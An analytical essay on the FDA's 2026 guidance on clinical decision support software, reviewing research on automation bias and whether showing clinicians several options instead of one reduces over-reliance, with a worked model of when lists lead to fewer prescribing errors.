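Lazarus named no product with a padded list, so it is hard to tell how common such products were. Even if they were rare, the 2022 rule gave developers a reason to list drugs that the guidelines advise against for the patient with the mechanical valve, and the FDA was right to remove that incentive.

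The new policy relies on clinicians to check the reasoning behind a recommendation, but Lazarus doubted that busy physicians would click through layers of explanation when the answer looked reasonable. He also feared that recommendations would acquire more authority than their evidence deserved, and that commercial pressure would lead some developers to interpret "clinically appropriate" aggressively. His doubt about physicians applies to lists too, because a physician who never opens the explanation can take the first entry. This is a reason to doubt that Criterion 4 protects patients, whether the program shows one option or five. The worry about commercial pressure is specific to the 2026 policy, since under the 2022 rule a developer gained nothing by claiming that only one option was appropriate.

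Gonzalez and Newberger thought the FDA had sometimes been too strict with low-risk software, but they still asked whether it had now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worried about software that gives clinicians risk scores or likely diagnoses without proper validation. Software that lists several options can also be poorly validated, and in 2022 it could already reach the market without FDA review. The 2026 policy allows more products to do so, and some of them give the clinician no alternative to compare with a faulty recommendation.

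Goodman and Morgan (2026), clinical safety researchers at the University of Maryland, focused on generative AI in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*. They expected many tools that suggest diagnoses to reach clinics without the FDA vetting that the earlier policy would probably have required. How many do so depends on Criterion 4, which the new policy does not relax for these tools. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on legal liability for misdiagnosis, argues that generative language models cannot meet that criterion. If that is correct, the FDA's discretion does not cover these models.

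Goodman and Morgan also treated the choice between one answer and several as an open research question. They asked whether AI should suggest a long list of possible diagnoses or only the top ones until the clinician has ruled out the common causes. A clinician given too little information could miss a patient's illness, while one given too much could overlook important details or order needless tests. They called for controlled studies of how clinicians behave, followed by larger trials that track real decisions and patient outcomes. They warned that researchers would depend on companies to share the data.

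This uncertainty weakens the assumption in the FDA's 2022 guidance that a list was safer, but it does not show that a single recommendation is safe. The FDA cited no new research on either point when it changed its policy. Cooley criticized the agency for still basing its concern about automation bias on only the 2004 paper.

### Developments since March 2026

The FDA does not appear to have revised the policy since the March webinar. In September 2026 its website still listed the January guidance as the final version. Broader changes may follow. According to Arnold & Porter, Makary said in January that he planned to eliminate at least half of the agency's guidance documents on software and digital health, but he did not name them. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. Its priorities for fiscal year 2027 include draft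 guidance on generative AI and final guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their use, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Programs that give a single recommendation are still legally devices, so new device guidance could affect them even if the FDA does not change how it interprets Criterion 3.

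## What evidence did the FDA rely on?

The FDA cites only one paper on automation bias, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*. The agency cited it in 2022 for its claim about single outputs and in 2026 for its claim about urgency. The engineer Mary Cummings presented the six-page paper at an aerospace conference in 2004. The paper draws on aviation and military command, not medicine.

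The FDA may have evidence it does not cite. It says its advice on meeting Criterion 4 draws on its experience evaluating such software, but it describes no case of a clinician deferring to a program. In the letter that the Senate HELP Committee published in 2024, Senator Cassidy asked for any adverse event reports that showed automation bias affecting patient safety. The FDA does not appear to have answered publicly, so the 2004 paper is the only evidence that people outside the agency can check.

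### The Tomahawk experiment

The Tomahawk is a US Navy cruise missile with a range of about 1,000 miles. In the early 2000s the Navy was developing a version that a controller could redirect in flight, for example toward an enemy missile launcher that had just revealed its position. Cummings wanted to know how much the software should help the controller choose which missile to send.

In the 2004 paper's experiment, participants had to redirect one of 8 to 16 missiles in flight to a new target. Some saw an unranked list of the missiles that could reach it, and others saw a ranked list with a top candidate. Participants decided faster with the ranked list. They were no less accurate when the ranking was right, but they made more errors when it was wrong.

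The paper gives few details, but *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, has a longer account. The participants were 64 undergraduates from a course on human-machine interfaces. They trained for about an hour and a half and had to pass a quiz, which six other students failed.

Participants worked on paper, not on a computer. Each received a printed grid with missiles down the side and targets across the top. If a missile could still be sent to a target, the cell held a number in parentheses showing how much time remained to decide; otherwise it was empty. In the version with the decision aid, circles next to the numbers ranked three candidates, from white for a poor fit to black for the best. The ranking formula used the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and the target, and how long the missile could loiter. Participants circled their answer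 while fellow students timed them with stopwatches.

The ranking was wrong for half of the participants, because they had intelligence that the formula could not take into account. Elsewhere in the manuscript, Cummings and Guerlain give the example of an agency predicting that another target will soon appear. A controller who knows of this prediction might want to hold back the missile that the formula ranks first.

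The aid had a large effect on decision time (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001, partial eta squared = .374), accounting for about 37% of the variation that other factors in the analysis did not explain. People decided just as fast when the ranking was wrong. Overall, the aid did not significantly affect accuracy (p = .222), but participants with a wrong ranking were significantly less accurate than those with a correct one (p = .024).

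After these results, Cummings and Guerlain dropped the ranking from their next prototype. The computer would still find the missiles that could reach the target, but the controller would choose among them without a recommendation. They thought this design was more cautious for a weapon that nobody had yet learned to control. They planned to reconsider the ranking after more testing.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on speed. Each participant made only one decision with the aid, so only about 32 decisions involved wrong advice. (The 2004 paper describes two groups, but in the manuscript everyone did one trial with the aid and one without.) The significant result also compares wrong advice with right advice. A better test of whether the ranking misled people would compare wrong advice with no advice on the same problem, but the manuscript reports no such test. The participants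 with the wrong ranking had a harder problem, since they also had to take the intelligence into account, and some of them might have got it wrong without any ranking.

The statistics also have a problem. Cummings and Guerlain analyzed accuracy with McNemar's test, which compares paired answers, such as two from the same person, but by their description each participant saw either a right ranking or a wrong one, not both. They give no effect size for accuracy, acknowledge that the test does not establish cause and effect, and say only that the results "suggest" a bias.

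### Ranking versus filtering

Even without flaws, this experiment would not have tested the FDA's rule, because both versions showed several options. Both groups of missiles on the printed grid had already been through the same filter, and the only difference was the ranking.

| What the user sees | Part of the Tomahawk experiment? | Can it meet Criterion 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Several options, unranked | Yes | Yes |
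| Several options, ranked | Yes | Yes |
| One option | No | No |

In the 2004 paper, Cummings classified the ranked list as level 4 on the ten-level scale, where the computer suggests one alternative, but the FDA treats such a list as a set of options. The atrial fibrillation program that the FDA permits ranks treatments, so it resembles the version of the missile display that Cummings and Guerlain abandoned.

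The levels of automation are hard to assign consistently. In the manuscript, Cummings and Guerlain call the ranking aid level 2 when they describe the experiment, but elsewhere they put a recommendation of the best three missiles at level 4. By the scale's wording, a program that narrows the choice to three would be at level 3. If the researchers can place much the same display at two levels, a regulator will have trouble using the level of automation to decide which software is a device.

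To allow ranked lists but not single outputs, the FDA needed evidence that people make fewer errors when a program adds its second and third choices to its first. The experiment cannot provide that evidence, because nobody in it saw a single option. One could reasonably defend the FDA's use of the paper by arguing that if people follow a wrong option because the software ranks it first, they should be at least as likely to follow it when the software shows nothing else. But this argument also counts against ranked lists.

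The evidence it does offer points slightly the other way. The participants who followed the wrong ranking could see the other feasible missiles on the same sheet of paper. If the ranking caused their errors, seeing the alternatives was not enough to prevent them.

The FDA may have meant the footnote to support only the general idea of automation bias. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes the bias as a tendency to ignore contradictory information, or not to look for it, once a person has accepted a computer's solution as correct. The FDA's 2022 sentence is very similar, but it replaces the computer's solution with "a single output". The word "single" turns a description of automation bias into a claim about the number of options. Other researchers have compared forms of advice more directly, but the FDA did not cite them.

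### The cockpit monitoring study

In the 2004 paper, Cummings also reviews earlier research, including a 1999 study of simulated flying by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. The details are in Skitka's final report to NASA, in *Automation*.

Eighty undergraduates did a computer task that simulated some of the work of flying an airliner. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could make mistakes, but said that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

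Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, participants followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%), even though the gauges or the map contradicted it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) gives the same three percentages for the published article.

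The comparison between 41% and 3% is good evidence of automation bias, because both groups faced identical events. The 65% figure has no comparison group, because people without an aid cannot follow its instructions. The group with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the group without it. But that total counts every event equally, and in a hospital one wrong prescription may matter more than several correct reminders.

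On average, participants followed about two-thirds of the six wrong instructions, and fewer than a quarter of participants followed all six. Later accounts can overstate this result. In the 2006 article, Cummings correctly says that 39 of 40 participants made errors of commission, but also says that they "almost always" followed the wrong instructions.

For the FDA's purposes, the study shows that people often obey a single wrong instruction even when accurate information is on the same screen. It did not test whether they would have done better with a list of options, because the aid never offered one. The missed events are even weaker evidence about lists, since the aid displayed nothing when they happened.

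A second experiment in Skitka's report shows that training can reduce over-reliance without changing the form of the advice. It involved 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Those with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions, while those who were taught about automation bias followed 2.59. Adding "Verify" to each instruction made no significant difference, and neither did working in pairs.

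Aviation Today describes a simulator study in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Because the pilots were trained professionals, the study makes it harder to dismiss the student results, although a pilot who believes an engine is burning is under more pressure than most physicians choosing a drug.

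### What can a 2004 paper support today?

The difference between the experiments and clinical practice is a bigger problem than the paper's age. A physician using non-device CDS has professional training and an explanation of the recommendation, and should have enough time to read it. The students with the printed grid were timed and were not responsible for a patient. Cooley objected that the paper is older than the widespread use of smartphones. People may have become more skeptical or more trusting of computers since 2004, but there is no reason to assume that they stopped over-relying on them.

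Later research supports the general claim. A review of earlier studies, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that people make errors of both omission and commission when decision aids are imperfect. It also found that both experts and novices become complacent about automation when they are doing several tasks at once, and that simple practice does not prevent this. The blog Ethical Psychology (2026) summarizes a systematic review of 74 studies from health care, aviation and human-computer interaction that found automation bias to be a robust effect. The FDA would have had a much better answer to critics who doubt that the bias exists if it had cited work of this kind.

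The FDA would have had a harder time finding support there for its rule about options. According to the blog's summary, the bias was weaker when software provided information instead of a recommendation. This is a reason to show a physician the patient's test results without any advice, but not to show three recommended drugs instead of one.

There is also less research on current software than on older systems. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and described research on modern AI-driven workplaces as limited. A language model that argues fluently for its suggestion is very different from a black circle on a sheet of paper. The two older experiments can't show whether such a model would persuade more people when it is wrong or whether its explanation would help them notice the mistake.

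The FDA now uses the paper to support a claim about urgency, which is closer to the paper's subject. Cummings argues that automation bias is a particular problem under time pressure, and her 2006 article mentions the crews of Patriot missile batteries, who had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision. But neither the Tomahawk experiment nor the cockpit study compared hurried people with unhurried ones. The FDA does not need that comparison, because users of software for time-critical decisions lack the time to review its advice, and that alone makes the software fail Criterion 4.

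The paper is more directly relevant to military decision aids than to medicine, since choosing a missile for a target is a military decision. Yet a defense ministry that took the Tomahawk result at face value would restrict ranking. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a commander is safer with three ranked targets than with one.

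## Do lists of options reduce over-reliance?

Experiments give little reason to think that lists of options reduce over-reliance. People usually resist a computer's mistakes better when it gives them information without a recommendation. But the FDA's rule is based on a different claim, that a clinician relies less on several recommendations than on one, and few researchers have tested that. In a battlefield simulation from 2007, wrong advice misled people whether they saw one option, three options or a ranking of every option. In a trial published in April 2026, radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses followed a wrong first diagnosis more often than those who saw only one, although this result comes from very few cases.

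Researchers can detect over-reliance in an experiment only if the aid is sometimes wrong and they count those cases separately, because total accuracy can hide it. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases, and people who use it gain ten correct answers on those 80 but lose ten on the other 20. Their total is the same as without the aid, but they do much worse when the aid is wrong, which is when they most need their own judgment.

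### Information or a recommendation

Crocoll and Coury (1990) had participants identify and engage targets in an air-defense task, with help from an aid that made mistakes. Some participants saw status information about a target, and others saw a recommended identification. The aid's mistakes hurt performance more when it gave a recommendation. Participants with status information still had to identify the target themselves, which gave them a chance to notice an error.

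Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found a similar difference among pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. One aid told pilots whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane and left the response to them. The other also recommended a response. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that pilots made considerably more correct decisions with either aid when the aid was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, and the drop was larger with the aid that recommended a response. Most of the drop came from pilots who followed the aid even though they could feel that the aircraft was behaving differently.

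Neither experiment included a list of options. Even the milder icing aid named only one location for the ice. The medical equivalent is a program that names one disease, which the FDA treats as a specific output, just like a program that names one drug. A regulator who followed the icing experiment would be more lenient toward the program that names a disease than toward the one that names a drug.

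The advantage of information over recommendations doesn't appear in every experiment. In their own study, Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, the students had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected subsystem by hand during the repair. One group had no aid. The second group's aid named the fault, the third group's also listed the actions to take, and the fourth group's also carried out those actions once the student agreed. For most faults, students could check the aid's diagnosis by opening two to four readings.

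Students over-relied on all three aids. They did not rely more uncritically on the more automated ones, although the researchers had expected them to. One possible reason is that all three aids named a single fault, so a student who accepted a wrong diagnosis without checking it would go wrong with any of them. The experiment could also have missed a moderate difference because it had only about 14 students per group, if the groups were equal.

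Manzey and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with much the same task, in which 21% and 75% of participants acted on a wrong diagnosis. Few of those who had opened all the necessary readings made this mistake. The team's second experiment suggests that some people follow wrong advice because they stop checking, others because they discount a reading that contradicts the aid, and others because they look at the contradictory reading without taking it in. The last two are reasons to doubt that a list will protect users, because a physician can likewise look at a second and third option without considering them.

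Across 18 experiments that compared more automated aids with less automated ones, people performed better in routine operation when the computer did more of the task, but worse when it broke down and they had to take over. The harm was most likely when the computer selected an action instead of only analyzing information. This fits the results on icing and air defense, but a breakdown is easier to notice than bad advice. A pilot knows when the autopilot has switched itself off, whereas a physician who receives a poor drug recommendation sees a program that seems to be working normally.

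### Does a recommendation change how much evidence people want?

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) measured people's ability to judge evidence separately from the amount of evidence they demand. They showed 290 people in the United Kingdom sets of 16 words, some of which were red herrings, and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. One group had no help. The other four saw GPT-4 outputs, presented in different forms, that the researchers had selected to be right 70% of the time.

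Benk and Miller analyzed the answers with signal detection theory. The hit rate *H* is the share of real themes that a participant accepts, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of false themes they accept. The function *Z* converts each rate to a z-score. The participant's sensitivity, *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), measures how well they tell real themes from false ones. Their threshold, *c* = −0.5[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)], measures how much evidence they want before they accept a theme. At zero, they favor neither answer, and a positive value means they tend to answer "not present." For example, someone who accepts half of the real themes and 2% of the false ones has a threshold of about 1.03, which is very cautious.

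| What participants saw | Change in threshold compared with no help |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| A recommendation with a tool for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence and uncertainty, with no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

All three groups that saw a recommendation accepted themes on less evidence than the group without help. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants were fastest with the plain recommendation, at 28.9 seconds per decision, and slowest with evidence alone, at 48.5 seconds.

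The third row of the table is the most relevant to option lists. Participants in that group could explore alternatives to the recommendation, but their threshold fell about as far as it did with the recommendation alone, so access to alternatives did not restore the caution people showed without help. This is an indirect test of option lists, because participants answered a yes-or-no question rather than choosing among several treatments.

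It is also unclear whether the lower threshold did any harm. Participants in Benk and Miller's analysis started out very cautious, with a baseline threshold of 1.16, and were still cautious after a drop of 0.2 or 0.3. In a task where missing a real theme is as bad as accepting a false one, such a drop may be an improvement. The contrast between recommendations and evidence is also less sharp than it looks. The threshold also fell in the group with evidence alone, by about half as much as in the group with a plain recommendation, and a significant change in one group and a nonsignificant change in another do not show a significant difference between the two. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but they tested members of the public with varying knowledge of the task, not professionals.

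### One option, three options or all of them

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) came closest to testing the FDA's rule, 15 years before the agency wrote it. Their 18 participants viewed a simulated battlefield with enemy units, friendly units and a headquarters, and had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. A computer helped in one of four ways. It listed the possible pairings of enemy and friendly units with information such as the distances between them, ranked all the pairings, showed the top three, or showed only the best one.

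The aid was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in another. When it was right, people chose more accurately with a recommendation than with the plain list of pairings and distances. The benefit grew as the computer narrowed the choice, from the full ranking to the top three to the single best pairing. Recommendations also shortened decision times. But when the more reliable aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation and did not fall significantly with the plain list.

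| What participants saw | Could a medical program with this form of output meet Criterion 3? | Effect on accuracy when the 80% aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All pairings with distances, not ranked | Yes | No significant loss |
| All pairings, ranked | Yes | Sharp drop |
| The top three pairings | Yes | Sharp drop |
| The best pairing | No | Sharp drop |

The FDA's rule separates the last two rows of this table, but the results differ most between the first two. Wrong advice still misled participants who saw the full ranking, even though it listed every possible pairing, including the right one. A wrong ranking also seemed to mislead participants in the Tomahawk experiment.

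One likely explanation is that a ranking, however long, lets users skip evaluating the options themselves. Participants who saw a plain list of pairings and distances had to work out which enemy was the most dangerous, so they were less likely to repeat the computer's mistake. But because the plain list also included distances, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of leaving out the ranking from the effect of showing the data.

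The experiment also gives some support to the FDA's assumption that lists are safer than single recommendations. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid gave one specific recommendation. If so, the top three and the full ranking were somewhat safer than the single pairing. But the experiment had only 18 participants, too few to measure such a difference precisely, so it is better evidence that ranked lists are risky than that they are exactly as risky as single recommendations.

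Wrong advice did more harm when it came from the more reliable aid. People who rarely see an aid fail have less reason to check it, so improving the software can increase over-reliance. Total errors may still fall, since there is less wrong advice to follow. But a rule about the form of advice then has to reduce over-reliance among users who trust the program more.

Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, tested 100 young adults on the same battlefield task, with an aid that gave a single recommendation. They chose participants by genotype because they were studying why some people over-rely more than others. Each participant had ten seconds per decision and could click a button to see the distances the recommendation was based on. Without the aid, the two genetic groups chose correctly 83.9% and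 82.5% of the time. With an aid that was right 80% of the time, they reached 89.9% and 87.6%, which was better than either the people or the aid alone.

These averages allow a rough estimate of how much wrong advice reduced accuracy. With an aid that was always right, the two groups chose correctly about 94% of the time. If they did equally well whenever the 80% aid was right, they must have chosen correctly about 74% and 64% of the time when it was wrong. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points in the first group and 19 in the second. Right advice, which was four times as common, raised it by 10 or 11 points in both. A single recommendation can cause automation bias and still improve accuracy overall. Nobody in this experiment saw a list, so it cannot show whether a list would have kept the gains and reduced the losses.

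Involving people more in producing the options can also worsen performance. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which 30 people ran a simulation while the computer took over different parts of the work. They performed significantly worse when they generated options jointly with the computer than when either generated them alone. When the computer selected the option, they had a lower workload and better awareness of the situation, but performed only slightly better. A physician who adds a fourth drug to a program's list of three is also generating options jointly with a computer. The two cases are only loosely similar, though, because the physician can think about one patient at a time, while the people in the simulation had to keep up with a changing situation.

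### Radiologists with one diagnosis or five

The most direct medical test is a randomized trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, and gave each 20 real cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists wrote their diagnoses in their own words, as they would in practice.

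One group worked without help, and the other three received advice from GPT-4. The first group with advice saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second saw the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification. The third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. A product like this would be a device in any of these formats because it analyzes medical images and so fails Criterion 1, but the comparison is still relevant to the claim behind the FDA's reading of Criterion 3.

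| Advice | Model's diagnosis correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no help | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% first, 80% anywhere in the list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The last column shows ranges because Spitzer and colleagues separated wrong diagnoses that came with a correct explanation from those that came with a wrong one. When the advice was a list, they counted a radiologist as following it if the radiologist's diagnosis matched the first entry. The group shown five diagnoses accepted a wrong first answer at more than twice the rate of the group shown one, although on the FDA's theory it should have been the least likely to do so.

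This result is too weak to show that lists make over-reliance worse. With only 20 cases, the percentages mean that the single diagnosis was wrong in five cases and the first entry in the list was wrong in seven. In at least two cases, then, GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first in the list but gave the right one when it had to name only one. If the wrong diagnosis in those cases was especially tempting, many radiologists would have chosen it without any help, and the trial would still have counted them as following the advice. A fairer test would show the same wrong diagnosis alone to one group and at the top of a list to another, and would check how often unaided radiologists choose it.

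The justifications also complicate the comparison, because the list gave a reason for each entry and averaged 209 words, while the single diagnosis had 63 words and little reasoning. Radiologists may have followed the first entry because it came with an argument. The length of the text is not enough to explain the difference, since the group that saw one diagnosis with reasoning had almost as much to read, at 189 words, and followed wrong advice only 30% of the time.

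Another analysis by Spitzer and colleagues is more favorable to lists. It included only cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. On these cases, radiologists without help were right 77.6% of the time, those who saw one diagnosis 89.6%, and those who saw the list 95.8%. These rates are so high that GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all of the cases. The analysis therefore suggests that radiologists can use a list well when its first entry is correct, but it provides little evidence about what they do when the first entry is wrong.

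After adjustment for decision time and the length of the advice and the answers, the radiologists with the list did 4.8 points worse than those without help. This figure needs caution because a list takes longer to read than a single diagnosis, and adjusting for that time removes part of the list's effect on clinicians.

The trial's clearest finding is that radiologists made the most accurate decisions when they saw one diagnosis with reasoning, 9.7 points ahead of the list. Part of this lead may exist because the model's diagnosis was correct more often in that format than the first entry in the list. Still, a rule based on the number of options would have favored the list over the format that helped radiologists most. GPT-4 is also old by 2026 standards. A stronger model would put fewer wrong diagnoses first, but if clinicians behave like the participants in the battlefield simulation,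 they would also check its advice less.

### What a list can add

A list can also help by reminding a clinician of something they had not considered. In the radiology trial, the first entry was wrong in seven cases, and the correct diagnosis appeared lower in the list in three of them. In the other four it was not listed, so even a radiologist who rejected the first entry and read the rest carefully had to find the answer alone.

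*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* gives a better idea of this benefit. Twenty clinicians worked on 302 difficult cases from published reports. They listed possible diagnoses without help, then revised the list using either ordinary search tools or those tools plus AMIE, a language model built for diagnostic reasoning. The correct diagnosis was among the clinicians' first ten in 36.1% of cases without help, 44.4% with search tools and 51.7% with AMIE added.

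This is good evidence that a program's suggestions can broaden a clinician's thinking, but it doesn't show that lists reduce over-reliance. No group saw a single diagnosis from AMIE, and a clinician can list the correct diagnosis eighth and treat the patient for the one listed first. AMIE alone included the correct diagnosis among its first ten in 59.1% of cases, so clinicians with its help still missed some diagnoses that it had listed.

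Over-reliance is also harder to define when people see several answers. Spitzer and colleagues measured reliance as agreement with the first entry. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which several AI systems advise the same person and may disagree. The researchers counted participants as relying on the panel if they followed the majority. Both definitions are reasonable, but they have different implications for a regulator. A physician who always takes the second drug in a list, without checking any of them, relies on the program completely, but an experiment that measures only agreement with the first entry would record that physician as overriding the program.

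### When does a list lead to fewer errors?

A list reduces total errors only if it prevents more mistakes when the program is wrong than it causes when the program is right. Suppose a program advises on 1,000 prescriptions, and its first choice is right for 900 and wrong for 100. One version of the program shows only the first choice, and another adds a second and third option.

Physicians who see one drug follow it in 50% of the cases where it is wrong, which produces 50 errors. In the other 50 cases, they find the right drug themselves. They also reject the right drug 1% of the time, which adds 9 errors, for a total of 59. Physicians who see the list follow a wrong first choice 30% of the time, which produces 30 errors. But the additional options lead them to reject the right drug 2% of the time, which adds 18 errors. Their total is 48, so the list prevents 11 errors.

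The table changes one assumption at a time. In every case, physicians accept a wrong drug 50% of the time when they see it alone, and they reject the right drug 1% of the time without a list and 2% with one.

| Situation | First choice right | Wrong first choice followed with the list | Errors with one option | Errors with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list makes physicians more critical | 90% | 30% | 59 | 48 |
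| The same, with a more accurate program | 98% | 30% | 20 | 26 |
| The list makes no difference to over-reliance | 90% | 50% | 59 | 68 |
| The list makes over-reliance worse | 90% | 60% | 59 | 78 |

In the second row, the list still makes physicians more critical, but it leads to more errors overall. The program now gives wrong advice to only 20 patients, so there is little for the list to prevent, while there are 980 patients for whom it can tempt the physician away from the right drug. If *p* is the share of first choices that are right, the list reduces total errors when

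(1 − *p*) × (reduction in following wrong advice) > *p* × (increase in rejecting right advice).

If a list reduces the following of wrong advice by 20 percentage points but increases errors by 1 point when the advice is right, it prevents as many errors as it causes when the program is right about 95% of the time. The list is safer than a single recommendation only if the program is less accurate than that. For a program that is right 98% of the time, the list would have to reduce the following of wrong advice by 49 points, from 50% to 1%, to prevent as many errors as it causes. A rule that requires lists from every program would therefore help most with mediocre programs and might do harm with excellent ones.

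The example treats all errors as equally bad, which favors the single recommendation. Following a badly wrong first choice may do the patient much more harm than switching from the best drug to a nearly equivalent one, which may do none. If the 18 errors that the list causes when the program is right are mostly harmless, the list is the better choice even for a very accurate program. The example also assumes that a physician who rejects a wrong drug always finds the right one. This is optimistic for both versions, but the right drug would be easier to find if it were on the list.

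A list also takes longer to read than a single recommendation. Suppose the difference is 20 seconds, about the same as between the fastest and slowest displays in Benk and Miller's experiment. Over 1,000 prescriptions this adds about five and a half hours, or half an hour of a physician's time for each error prevented in the first row of the table. That is little time if the error is the wrong chemotherapy drug, but a lot if it is a slightly less suitable allergy tablet. Physicians who can't spare the 20 seconds may also just take the first entry, in which case they follow wrong advice as often as they would have without the list.

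## Can a list steer a choice as strongly as a directive?

A list can steer clinicians as strongly as a single recommendation, and in one trial it steered them more strongly. Developers can also push users toward one entry by ranking it first, preselecting it, arranging the screen to favor it or adding weaker entries beside it. Such a product still shows several options, so it can meet Criterion 3. The evidence that these techniques work is strong for preselection and mixed for the other three.

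*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, published by Altinger, Maher and colleagues in November 2025, reports a trial that compared one suggestion with several. The trial gave 402 US physicians two written cases. In one, a patient with chronic back pain asks for three more days of oxycodone, an opioid. When the physician starts the order, an alert suggests an anti-inflammatory drug instead. Physicians switched 30.5% of the time when the alert named one drug, and 56.4% of the time when it named two, three or four. The other case, about a referral for hip surgery, showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with 57.5% switching after one suggestion and 67.8% after several.

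The number of options alone could explain part of this, since a physician who chose at random would switch half the time with one alternative and two-thirds of the time with two. But that physician would switch 80% of the time with four alternatives, and the actual rate was 55.2%, the same as with two.

All the drugs in the alert were anti-inflammatories, a single class with similar benefits and risks. Physicians could choose among them, but the longer list mainly affected whether they switched from the opioid. The allergy program in the FDA's 2022 guidance has the same structure: it picks a class of drug and lists the medicines in it. In the trial, keeping the original plan and switching were both reasonable, so the results show how much a list can influence physicians, but not whether they would follow bad advice.

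### Ranking one option first

The FDA accepts prioritized lists, although a wrong ranking seemed to mislead people in the Tomahawk experiment. The clinical evidence on ranking is thin.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed a list of possible diagnoses with brief reasons. In the others, it produced suggestions that the physician could not see. The researchers could therefore estimate how often physicians would have made the assistant's mistakes on their own, which the radiology trial did not do.

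When the assistant rated a wrong diagnosis as highly likely, physicians put that diagnosis first in 55.8% of consultations with the list and 38.8% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and one of the researchers is affiliated with the assistant's maker. If it is real, the list led physicians to put first a wrong diagnosis they otherwise would not have in about one in six of these consultations. Overall, the list helped physicians include the correct diagnosis among their final three, which they did in 74.6% of cases with it and 62.3% without it. No group saw a single diagnosis, so the study did not test whether the list misled physicians less than a directive would have.

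*The Impact of Changes to an Electronic Admission Order Set on Prescribing* (2020) reports on an intensive care unit that wanted residents to order more lactated Ringer's, an intravenous fluid. The hospital moved it above normal saline in the menu residents use to admit patients, but orders for it fell from 17 to 4 per 100 patients. The new ranking probably didn't cause the fall, because the later patients needed less fluid and orders for saline fell too. Still, first place did not guarantee more orders. Adding an option had a larger effect. When the hospital put a second class of stomach drug on the same menu, orders for that class rose from none to 20 per 100 patients.

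### Preselecting a default

A default is the option that takes effect if the user does nothing. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a 2023 systematic review, covers nine cases in which hospitals changed a default in their software. All nine changes shifted clinicians' orders substantially, although several of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In the clearest case, a hospital wanted more platelet counts after blood transfusions. Clinicians ordered the count for 7% of patients before the hospital changed the default and 59.4% afterwards. The rate fell to 7.5% once the hospital changed the default back, which is strong evidence that the default caused the increase.

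*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of a stronger default at 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. An algorithm identified patients with advanced cancer who might benefit from palliative care. In about half of the clinics, the software notified the clinician that a referral would go ahead unless the clinician opted out and gave a reason. If the clinician did not opt out within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient to offer an appointment. Clinicians let the referral stand for 265 of 296 patients (89.5%). In these clinics, 43.9% of patients saw a palliative care specialist, compared with 8.3% in the other clinics.

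The nurse's call accounts for some of that difference, so the difference overstates the effect of the default alone. The design also went beyond advice. Software that gives a person limited time to veto an action before proceeding is at level 6 on the ten-level scale, well above the option lists at levels 2 and 3. The referrals may have helped patients, since a smaller share of those who died had received chemotherapy or similar treatment in their last two weeks (6.5% against 16.1%). Hospitals often use defaults to move clinicians toward better care, but a default would work just as well for a drug that the program had chosen wrongly.

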